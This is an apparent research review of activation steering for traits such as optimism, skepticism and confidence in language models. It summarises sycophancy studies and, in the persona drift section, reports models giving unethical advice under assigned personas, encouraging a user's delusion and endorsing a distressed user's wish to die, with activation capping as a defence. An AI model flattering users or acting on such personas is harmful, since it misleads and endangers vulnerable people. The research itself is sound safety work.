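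Converting the scores back into sums shows, however, that post-training moves probability estimates in opposite directions in the two families. The smallest Llama's estimates added up to about 66 before post-training and 107 after it. Qwen3-14B's sum fell from 116 to almost exactly 100, which made the model consistent, while Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 88 to 79, which made it less consistent. The paper doesn't report the difference between the two estimates for these pairs, which would show whether post-training also makes models more hopeful. For the two largest Llamas, only about 60 percent of the pretrained versions' answers were usable.

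Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 in its system prompt that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, to 46.0. They compare the drop with the model's Skew of +10.0 and conclude that the warning removed about a third of the bias.

But an average estimate and a sum of two estimates are different quantities. If the estimates of success and failure each fell by 3.6 points, Skew would fall by 7.2. If the model followed the warning exactly, lowering its estimates of success and raising its estimates of failure by the same amount, Skew wouldn't change. The experiment shows that the warning lowered one model's estimates somewhat, but not how much of any optimism it removed.

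In a pilot study with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the formula to two other pairs of ratings. For the first pair, they asked how strongly the model would recommend taking an action and, separately, not taking it. Six of the seven models had negative scores, down to −69.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. For the second pair, they asked how significant the opportunities and the risks were, and all seven models had positive scores, from about +16 to +42. Cho and Koshiyama interpret the negative scores as caution in recommendations and the positive scores as a focus on opportunities, and conclude that a model's bias can reverse depending on the task.

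A score of −69.6, however, means that Llama's two ratings added up to only about 30, so it recommended neither option strongly. A cautious adviser would give a low rating to acting and a high rating to not acting, and would score near zero. Similarly, the positive scores mean that the models' combined ratings for opportunities and risks were high. The pilot shows that models give high ratings for significance and low ratings for recommendations, which is different from being hopeful or cautious.

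### Choices

To find out whether a model's advice is bolder than its risk estimates justify, researchers have to record both those estimates and the model's choices.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) measured the risk attitudes of six models and 100 people. The participants flew a simulated drone in uncertain wind, decided how urgently patients needed care, and divided up an investment portfolio. In each task, they first reported how risky the situation was and then chose one of several actions, ranked from cautious to bold. The researchers fitted a curve that gives the expected decision, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest), at every level of perceived risk. A model's risk attitude is the average height of its curve. If two models rate the risk at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first tends to choose a 2 and the second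 a 4, the second has the bolder attitude at that level of perceived risk.

Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. xAI's Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical orders), and it is 1.00 without Grok 4. Sun and colleagues report only this figure, but the rankings they describe imply a value of about 0.62 for all six models. The models did not keep the same order across tasks in the steepness of their curves, which shows how strongly their decisions responded to perceived risk.

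This is moderate evidence that some models have a general attitude to risk. It also suggests that choices can vary independently of beliefs, because the method compares decisions at the same level of reported risk. However, the reports may themselves be biased and, as with Skew, a tendency to give high numbers could look like a trait. If two models take identical actions, but one habitually reports the risk as 0.8 and the other as 0.6, the first will seem more willing to accept danger.

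In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared choices with reported mood in four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. In each round of a 90-round game, the model chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds, it rated its happiness from 0 to 100. The researchers treated each rating as a baseline plus the fading effects of recent rewards and surprises, so the baseline is roughly the mood a model reports when there have been no recent rewards or surprises. They compared the models with 747 people who had played a visual version of the game.

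All four models had a higher baseline mood than people, and it didn't differ significantly between versions, but their choices changed. GPT-4 gambled about as often as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o gambled more, and GPT-4.1 gambled more still, about as often as people. Loss aversion is the factor by which a loss outweighs an equal gain. It is 1 for someone who treats the two equally and 2 for someone who minds losing 10 points as much as they would like winning 20. The estimate was highest for GPT-3.5 and had fallen below 1 by GPT-4.1.

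The newer models therefore made riskier choices, but their reported mood was no better. That counts against a simple link between cheerfulness and boldness, though the sample is small, with only four old models from one company. Reported happiness also differs from optimism because it describes how things are now, not how they will turn out. The high baseline could be another case of a bias toward high numbers.

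### Whether the three move together

The available evidence suggests that tone, probability estimates and choices are at least partly separate in language models. The most direct test would be to steer a model's optimism and then ask it for probabilities, but no such study seems to have been published.

The experiments closest to adjusting optimism involve emotions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (*Sparks of Rationality*, 2026) found that fear made a model gamble less, and worked out from its choices how much weight it gave each probability. But the questions stated the probabilities, so the results don't show whether fear changes a model's own probability estimates. Zhou (*FearCaut-Qwen*, 2026) steered a model that judges earthquake damage from photographs. Adding a fear vector made it declare many more buildings unsafe, while a happiness vector of matched strength had no significant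 effect.

The separation between words and choices is clearer for risk-taking. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of computing a vector that should make a model take more risks. Five used descriptions of a person, such as one who "seeks thrills and adventure", or a Big Five profile common among risk-takers. The researchers added each vector to four open models and measured the effect on two questionnaires and two tasks, the Columbia Card Task and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. They counted an effect only if it was much larger than the effects of random vectors.

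Kocielnik and colleagues tested five kinds of vector based on descriptions in four models, using two measures of self-description and two of behavior. These vectors passed 31 of the 40 tests of self-description and none of the 40 tests of behavior, and stronger steering didn't help. Vectors computed from the model's own choices in a task passed all 16 tests of behavior, but only 7 percent of their effect carried over to the other task. Their effects on self-description were weak and inconsistent. The researchers could make a model describe itself as a risk-taker while it played more cautiously, or the reverse, by combining the two types of vector, description-based and choice-based, with opposite signs. This worked for 69 to 89 percent of the combinations they tried, depending on the model.

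One of the five failed methods is essentially the one Zeng and colleagues used for optimism. An optimism vector made this way could therefore raise a judge's score, and even make the model call itself an optimist, without changing its decisions. This is plausible but not demonstrated, because the evidence concerns risk-taking and comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In other circumstances, positive steering does change later choices. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), seven open models wrote several short passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". While a model wrote about one of the places, the researchers added a vector that separates pleasant states from unpleasant ones. They then turned off the steering and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. More positive steering made the passages more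 positive and the model more likely to choose that zone.

The wording of the text explained only part of the effect on choice. In another version of the experiment, the models wrote all the text without steering, and Berg and Kaiser applied the vector only while each model reprocessed the passages about one zone. The text was identical in every condition, but the stored results of the model's earlier computations differed. The effect on choice remained clear in five of the seven models. A positive tone and a choice can therefore have a common cause inside the model. But the models were choosing the more pleasant of two labels and had no odds to estimate and nothing to lose, so the result is weak evidence about whether a cheerful model would take a bad gamble.

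A direct test of an optimism control could use the baker's decision. Researchers would steer the model at several strengths, have a judge score the tone, and ask the model for the chances of survival and of failure in separate conversations. If the chance of survival rose relative to the chance of failure, the forecast would have become more optimistic. The researchers would then ask the model whether to renew the lease at a stated chance of survival, say 50 percent, which is below the break-even point of 57 percent. If steering made the model recommend renewal more often at those fixed odds, it would have changed the model's attitude to risk, whether or not it also changed the forecasts. Using real businesses with known outcomes would also show whether the optimism makes the forecasts more or less accurate.

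## Skepticism: toward users, claims and the model's own answers

Skepticism also covers several tendencies, which differ in what the model doubts. Suppose the baker tells a chatbot that sales will double next year because an office block is opening nearby. A model that is skeptical of users might disagree even if the baker sounds certain. A model that is skeptical of claims would ask for evidence, such as how many people will work there, whoever made the claim. A model that is skeptical of its own answers would warn that its estimate of the bakery's chances is rough. The Epistemic Caution factor in *Persona Cartography* seems closest to this last tendency.

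These tendencies can conflict. If the baker responds to the estimate with "Are you sure?", a model that is skeptical of the user keeps its answer, while one that is skeptical of itself reconsiders. A single "skepticism" control could therefore make a model either more or less likely to change its answer.

### Sycophancy and the Skeptic vector

Skepticism toward users is the proposed remedy for sycophancy. Agreement from a sycophantic model gives the user no information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) explain in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that people give higher ratings to replies that affirm them, so a model trained on those ratings learns to agree.

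Researchers usually reduce sycophancy by steering with a vector computed from examples of it. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether vectors for skeptical characters would work as well. They took vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate from Lu and colleagues' published library. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations in the role and in its default persona, scaled to a length of 1. For comparison, they computed a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 questions with sycophantic and honest answers.

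The test consisted of 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states an opinion, and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The main measure compares the probabilities of the two:

sycophancy logit = ln *p*(matching answer) − ln *p*(other answer)

A value of 0 means that the model finds both answers equally likely, and a value of 1.1 means that it finds the matching one three times as likely. Before steering, Gemma 2 27B had an average of 1.01 and chose the matching answer 59.7 percent of the time. Qwen 3 32B had an average of 3.00 and chose it 84 percent of the time. Kelkar and colleagues selected the steering strengths on a mostly separate set of questions, then measured how much each vector changed the logit and the share of matching answers:

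| Vector | Gemma, logit | Gemma, answers | Qwen, logit | Qwen, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

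On average, the three role vectors had 68 percent of the purpose-built vector's effect on the logit in Gemma and 98 percent in Qwen. If we count answers instead, the figures are 103 percent in Gemma and only 62 percent in Qwen. The Judge vector accounts for much of the difference. A logit of 3.00 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the user's opinion. Lowering it by 1.70 leaves odds of almost 4 to 1, so the model would still give the same answer.

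Some of the effect on Qwen may also come from adding any vector at all. Random vectors of the same strength lowered its logit by 0.76 on average, about 40 percent of the role vectors' average effect, though their effects varied widely. The same may be true of the purpose-built vector, since random vectors at its strength lowered the logit by 1.10. The evidence is stronger for Gemma, where all three role vectors had a much larger effect than random ones.

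Philosophical questions rarely have an agreed answer, so the test can't distinguish a model that thinks for itself from one that contradicts everybody. Kelkar and colleagues therefore gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, all 16 replies contained the correct fact, as they did without steering and with the purpose-built vector. With the Devil's Advocate vector, 13 replies did and three were unclear. These results are reassuring, but 16 claims is a small sample. A vector that caused an error on one claim in ten would still produce no errors in 16 claims about 19 percent of the time.

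### Whether skepticism and sycophancy are opposites

Skepticism and sycophancy don't seem to be two ends of one scale, because steering Gemma toward agreeable characters barely made it more sycophantic. Kelkar and colleagues tried Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator, which raised the sycophancy logit by only 0.03 on average, and one of the three lowered it slightly. They also tried Qwen, but it was a poor test because it already agreed with users 84 percent of the time. The Pacifist vector also made Qwen's text incoherent, with the phrase "the truth that is the truth" repeated.

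Steering with two other critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in both models. Gemma became less sycophantic when steered toward these roles, but Qwen did so when steered away from them. Choosing the direction based on the name "Contrarian" would therefore have been a mistake in Qwen.

The vectors don't lie along a single line either. In Gemma, the Judge vector was more similar to Peacekeeper than to Skeptic or Devil's Advocate. Every role vector was also nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built one, with cosine similarities between −0.17 and 0.17. In Gemma, the similarities for the critical roles were zero or slightly positive. Because the purpose-built vector points toward sycophancy, geometry alone would predict that adding the Skeptic vector leaves sycophancy unchanged or raises it slightly. The two vectors have similar effects despite their different directions,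 which fits the earlier point about non-identifiability.

A different method may still make it possible to adjust sycophancy in both directions. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, used PCA to find 100 to 150 dimensions that capture the varied differences between sycophantic and honest activations. As the model writes, their method multiplies the part of each activation in those dimensions by β² and the rest by β. Values of β above 1 made three models more honest, and values below 1 made them more sycophantic. The rank correlation between the setting and the behavior averaged 0.92, compared with −0.12 for ordinary mean-difference steering.

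Chen and colleagues warn that setting the control too high makes the model over-correct and reject valid opinions. A smoothly adjustable control can therefore still fail to distinguish users who are right from those who are wrong.

### Disagreeing with true statements

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) looked for over-correction by presenting Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics, each as the user's opinion. On some topics the model agreed with both sides, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Buchan then steered the model with the difference between its average activations when it disagreed and when it agreed.

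Agreement fell by 89 percent on the topics where the model had accepted both sides. But it also fell by 20 percent on well-established facts, such as the Earth being round. An evaluation that used only false statements would not have shown the drop on facts, because the model already rejected false statements.

Buchan's result is compatible with Qwen's 16 correct answers. Buchan scored whether the model answered yes or no, while Kelkar and colleagues checked whether the correct fact appeared anywhere in the reply. A reply that opens with "I must respectfully disagree" and then states the fact correctly would count as a failure in Buchan's study and a success in Kelkar's.

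More precise steering seems possible if the examples separate agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. Buchan's vector contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, so it was not built to isolate sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) computed a separate vector for each kind of agreement. In Qwen3-30B, the two vectors were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a similarity of about 0.07.

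Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers tested. The largest change in any other measured behavior averaged 1.0 point. However, the main experiment used only questions the model could answer, and the model's sycophancy started near zero. The experiment shows that researchers can add sycophancy without disturbing genuine agreement, which is easier than removing sycophancy from a model that already has it.

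### When the user is the skeptic

When a user doubts a well-supported claim, a model that resists the user has to defend the claim. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Some versions of each question included a remark expressing the user's concern or skepticism. Cheon measured how often the replies used wording that asserts the scientific consensus.

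None of the models shifted toward presenting settled science as an open debate. On climate change, strong skepticism from the user almost tripled the rate of assertive wording in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.066 to 0.185. The rate rose by 0.054 in Qwen2.5 7B, which also softened its tone. Mistral 7B hardly changed. Expressions of concern had almost no effect on any of them, so the models were responding to the user's doubt and not just to emotion about the subject.

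When a skeptical user repeated a myth, Llama's rebuttal became more assertive if the myth was about climate change but weaker if it was about vaccines. The drop for vaccines was small (0.050), but a weak rebuttal could do the most harm on that topic. In conversations about climate change with five increasingly skeptical messages, Llama's rebuttals of myths grew stronger while its statements of fact grew weaker.

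Cheon argues that Mistral stayed steady only because it barely registered the user's doubt. A simple classifier could detect whether the user was skeptical with perfect accuracy from Llama's or Qwen's activations, but with only 72 percent accuracy from Mistral's. This evidence is suggestive at best. Mistral became more assertive over five messages, so it must register sustained doubt in some form.

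### Giving evidence its proper weight

Doubt is indiscriminate if it reduces the influence of every claim alike, and it tracks evidence if well-supported claims keep more of their influence. Bayes' rule gives an ideal standard for the second kind:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a message is if its claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model leans toward A. A textbook that is right 95 percent of the time supports B, so its ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A user who is only guessing has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing, but a sycophantic model might treat the guess as if its ratio were 4. Now suppose that a skepticism setting halves the weight of every message, which means taking the square root of each ratio:

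| Chance of B before | Message for B | Ideal chance after | Sycophantic model | With half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | User's guess | 30% | 63% | 46% |
| 30% | Textbook | 89% | 89% | 65% |
| 10% | User's guess | 10% | 31% | 18% |
| 10% | Textbook | 68% | 68% | 33% |

When the model starts at 30 percent, the setting works fairly well, because the model now keeps A when the user guesses and still switches to B for the textbook. When it starts at 10 percent, the same setting makes it ignore a textbook that ought to change its answer. The setting could remove the influence of the user's guess completely only by giving every message, including the textbook, a weight of zero.

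Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off in commercial models. They added a claim to factual questions, attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, and counted how often the model adopted it. In half of the cases, the claim was correct and the model's first answer was wrong. Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, since it adopted 21 percent of users' claims, compared with Sonnet's 78 percent. But it also adopted only 27 percent of the trustworthy sources' claims, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. Attributing a claim to a trustworthy source instead of the user therefore raised adoption by only 6 percentage points for Opus, compared with 20 for Sonnet.

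Opus may simply have been surer of its answers, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself, before and after prompts or steering meant to reduce sycophancy. Models that became less willing to follow the user also became less willing to follow reliable sources, and the two declines correlated at about 0.9. The models deferred just as much when told the user would never see the answer. This suggests that they give a user's opinion too much weight as evidence, rather than only trying to please.

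Training can partly separate resistance to pressure from willingness to update on good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models on four sets of questions. Training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure reduced how often it abandoned correct answers on a fact-checking task by 33 percentage points. It also reduced how often the model corrected a wrong answer when shown good evidence, by about 50 points. Training for both goals together improved resistance and at least one measure of updating in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

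Asking for skepticism in a prompt doesn't ensure that the model will be skeptical of the right claims. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took reports of real medical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. They then asked nine models whether, for example, a bowling ball worked better than the comparison treatment. Without the reports, the models answered "Uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones, but they mostly accepted the results when given the reports.

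A prompt that encouraged skepticism made the models answer "Uncertain" more often, but on average every model's rate of that answer was less than 13 percentage points higher for altered treatments than for real ones. Newer models may do better, since those tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer the most capable. In this test, however, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

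### Doubting its own answers

A model can express self-doubt by stating how confident it is, and steering can control this stated confidence well. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could solve a problem, without solving it. They used 11 prompts, most of which urged some degree of caution or confidence, and computed a mean-difference vector from the high and low ratings.

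The stated confidence rose almost in a straight line with the steering strength. For math problems, the averages for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Strength | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |

A vector computed from math problems also worked on general knowledge questions, though much less strongly in Qwen2.5 7B than in Llama or Mistral.

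But a model's stated confidence has little relation to its chance of being right. Miao and Ungar had the models answer each question 50 times and fitted a second direction to the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, activations along this direction had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The direction for stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. The model's activations therefore contain usable information about which questions it will get wrong, but its stated confidence reflects little of it.

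The relationship between confidence and correctness was worse when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply. Miao and Ungar computed a direction for each by subtracting averages. The similarity between the two directions was up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When it also solved the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with high confidence tended to go with wrong answers.

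Turning down a model's confidence can make it accurate on average without showing which answers are more likely to be right. Suppose a model gives 80 percent confidence on two questions, and its real chances of being right are 90 and 40 percent. Lowering both figures to 65 percent makes the average correct, but the first is then 25 points too low and the second 25 points too high.

Miao and Ungar therefore gave each question its own steering strength. They estimated the probability of a correct answer from the model's activations, then looked up the strength that would make the model state that probability. On math problems, this reduced calibration error, here the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. In effect, the steering vector only sets the number the model states, and the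 separate estimate ties that number to the evidence.

It is harder to make a model change its answers only when they are wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If *a* is the share of first answers that are correct, *k* the share of correct answers the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

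change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before its final answer, it abandoned 13.6 percent of its correct answers and corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones. It had started with 66 percent correct, so its accuracy rose by about 5.7 points (0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6). With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly.

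Lee then steered the model toward keeping its answers, in a version of the test that didn't allow reasoning. The share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 6.1 percent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Accuracy stayed the same. The vector had made the model less likely to change its answers, whether right or wrong, but would have appeared to eliminate sycophancy if the test had counted only abandoned answers.

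Lee also tried applying the vector only when the first answer was probably correct. This would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points if Lee had known for certain which answers were correct. Lee's best predictor ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 81 percent of the time, but using such predictions raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Letting Qwen3-4B write a longer reply helped more than any of Lee's steering methods that didn't require knowing the answers.

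## Whether a trait setting holds across contexts

Most of the evidence on optimism and skepticism comes from short replies to one kind of question. A setting calibrated on such questions is much less useful if its effect changes when a user rephrases a question, asks for a summary instead of advice, or keeps talking for an hour.

Psychologists have long argued about a similar problem in people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the research and concluded that people's trait scores rarely correlated above about 0.30 with their behavior in a particular situation. He thought psychologists had overrated traits and underrated situations. Defenders of traits replied that average behavior is much more predictable than single acts. If behavior in any two situations correlates at only 0.2, an average over 20 situations still has a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of about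 0.83. Averaging helps a company describe its chatbot's typical reply, but the baker uses the chatbot in one situation at a time.

An adjustable trait can depend on context in two ways. Suppose a judge gives these optimism scores to a model before and after someone turns the trait up:

| Request | Default | Turned up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about the lease | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Ideas for a new cake | 40 | 60 | 20 |
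| A note to a grieving customer | 20 | 24 | 4 |

The default score differs across the three rows, as Mischel would expect. The setting still adds 20 points in the first two rows, but it does not carry over to the third, the note. Many studies measure how much a model's trait scores vary with context, but few measure how much the effect of a setting varies.

### Rewording and question order

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters two questionnaires: a 44-item one on the Big Five traits and a 27-item one on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They asked the questions one at a time in a single conversation, in 250 random orders, and computed the standard deviation of the answers to each question.

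Changing the order of the questions was enough to change the answers, even with the temperature at zero. Larger models were more consistent, but the answers of those with over 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. In models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the questions added to the variation. Rewriting the questions to suit language models didn't make the answers more consistent.

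Letting a model reason before answering usually made its answers less consistent, although the model often assigned higher probability to the tokens it wrote. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the model produces a different justification each time, which leads to a different answer. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made small models' answers much more variable and large models' answers more consistent.

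Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior, which goes further than their data. A Big Five score averages about nine answers. If each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.3/√9, or 0.1. The average would be less stable if reordering the questions shifted several answers in the same direction, and they report that reordering can shift trait scores a lot.

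Such variation matters more when someone wants to set the trait finely. The nine-level prompts described earlier changed GPT-4o's extraversion by about half a point per level, so a standard deviation of 0.3 could make neighboring levels hard to tell apart, but not the two extremes. This variation also supports neither side of Mischel's dispute, because changing the order of a questionnaire barely changes the situation.

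### Different inputs

Steering can have different effects on different questions even when the wording is similar. Earlier work found that a mean-difference vector may strengthen a behavior on average but still push some answers the wrong way. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for signs that predict this. Braun steered Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, and found two such signs in the activations used to compute the vectors.

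Steering was more reliable for behaviors whose training examples agreed more closely on a direction. Each pair of examples gives a step from the activation without the trait to the activation with it, and the trait vector is the average of these steps. Suppose two questions give steps of (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2). The average is (2, 0), and each step has a cosine similarity of over 0.99 with it. If the steps are (2, 3) and (2, −3), the average is also (2, 0), but the similarities are only 0.55, so adding the average vector is a poor substitute for either question's own step.

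The other sign is how cleanly the two groups of activations separate along the line between their averages. A standard measure is

*d*′ = distance between the averages / standard deviation within each group

If the averages are 2 units apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, *d*′ is 4. A cutoff halfway between two bell-shaped groups then misclassifies about 2 percent of examples. If the standard deviation is 2, *d*′ is 1 and the cutoff misclassifies 31 percent. Steering was also more reliable for behaviors with better separation.

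This seems to contradict Blas and colleagues, who found that activations for Yes and No answers separated perfectly but gave weak vectors. But they compared different kinds of examples for the same traits, while Braun compared different behaviors. Separation may therefore help predict which traits will respond reliably, without showing which kind of example to use.

Braun also computed vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. The failures therefore seem to come mainly from how the model represents a behavior, which a single straight direction may approximate badly. A researcher could check both signs for an optimism vector before steering with it, though Braun's evidence comes from one old model that only chose between two answers.

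### Different tasks

Researchers usually compute and tune a vector on short questions, but users also want emails, summaries and plans. To test whether this difference matters, Subbiah and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each of their 36 writing-style vectors using questions such as how to improve at public speaking. They then had Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write 125 summaries and 100 emails with the same vectors.

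Many styles changed considerably in strength between the short questions and the writing tasks, and summaries lost more of them than emails did. Writing in the second person and organizing text under headers carried over poorly in both models, but tweet style became much stronger in both, perhaps because a summary is already short. The researchers used different judges and scales for the questions and the writing tasks, so part of each change may come from the scoring. Still, the changes are large enough to suggest that a coefficient tuned on short questions needs checking on longer tasks.

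A trait setting's effect on choices can be even more specific to the task. The risk-taking vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues computed from a model's choices in one game had little effect in another. An optimism setting that makes a model favor renewing leases might have little effect when it plans a marketing budget.

In *HEART-Bench*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can choose what a given character would do in each of 64 situations. They created 11 characters, one high and one low in each Big Five trait and one neutral, and gave each 1,000 written memories. Experts settled on each character's response to every situation. The model then picked its character's response from four options. The other three were other characters' responses. In one situation, the character files the same complaint in all four options, and only the manner differs.

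Without memories, models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. With relevant memories, the best of 16 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64.9 percent. On a subset of 150 questions, it scored 64.0 percent and psychology students scored 80.8 percent.

The models had to infer the personality from the memories, so a wrong answer could mean that they misjudged the character or failed to apply what they had understood. When Peng and colleagues also supplied the personality profile, Gemini's score rose to 77.7 percent. It still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong, though some may be debatable, since three new experts unanimously picked the expected answer on only 89 percent of a sample.

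Averaged over all the models, accuracy with memories was 57.9 percent for the highly conscientious character and 28.1 percent for the one low in conscientiousness. Models may be better at predicting characters that resemble their own methodical default. If so, settings far from a model's default may hold less well across situations than settings close to it. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, because nobody steered the models.

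### Different personas

A company might use a trait vector in a chatbot that it has also told to play a character, such as a gruff old baker, but researchers normally compute the vector while the model is in its default persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed when researchers recomputed it under personas set by prompts. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in how steering changed behavior and in how well probes detected the trait.

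Suppose the optimism vectors for the default persona and the gruff baker have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Steering the baker with the default vector then moves it only 60 percent as far in the baker's own optimism direction as a baker vector of the same length would. For the same reason, a probe built on the default vector would measure the baker's optimism inaccurately. Trait vectors may work worst when a model has left its default persona, which is when a developer would most want to monitor or correct it.

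Some directions carry over between personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained linear probes on two open models to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. Personas can have very different preferences, yet they found a direction that kept tracking the model's choices as prompts and situations changed those choices. The two results are compatible, because a model could use one direction to represent preference in every persona while representing assertiveness differently in each. Optimism could behave either way, so its vector needs testing under every persona a product will use.

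### Long conversations

A model can also leave its default persona during a conversation, even if nobody asks it to play a role. To measure this persona drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users who wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each topic and measured how far each reply's activations lay along the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of the role vectors to the default persona.

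All three models stayed near their default while coding and writing but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI, whichever of three other models played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model close to its default. Confessions of vulnerability, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a distinctive literary voice moved it away.

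Most of the drift came from the user's latest message rather than from a slow build-up over the conversation. The content of that message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply lay on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the previous one. This is some of the strongest evidence for the situational view, though the latest message itself reflects the earlier conversation.

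A model can also move back toward its default. When prompted to play a broker of inside information, Qwen readily gave unethical advice. A series of ordinary how-to questions then brought it closer to its default, and it refused a later request about a fake passport in half of the attempts.

Replies near the default persona were very rarely harmful, and distance from it in one turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model answered a harmful question in the next. In one conversation, a user who believed that Qwen was awakening mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Leaving the default persona isn't harmful in itself, however, since "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from it and only "demon" is a worrying role.

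To prevent this, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which limits how far the activations can move from the default. If **v** is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

For example, suppose **v** is (1, 0) and the limit τ is 2. An activation of (2.6, 3) is above the limit along **v**, so it stays the same. An activation of (1.5, 3) is 0.5 below the limit, so it becomes (2, 3). Ordinary steering would have shifted both activations. Lu and colleagues set the limit close to the default persona's average position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

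Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent when prompts assigned the model a dangerous persona, without lowering scores on four ability tests. Such prompts worked 65 to 88 percent of the time without capping, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. The researchers used the same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new tests. When they replayed the two troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama recognized the user's distress.

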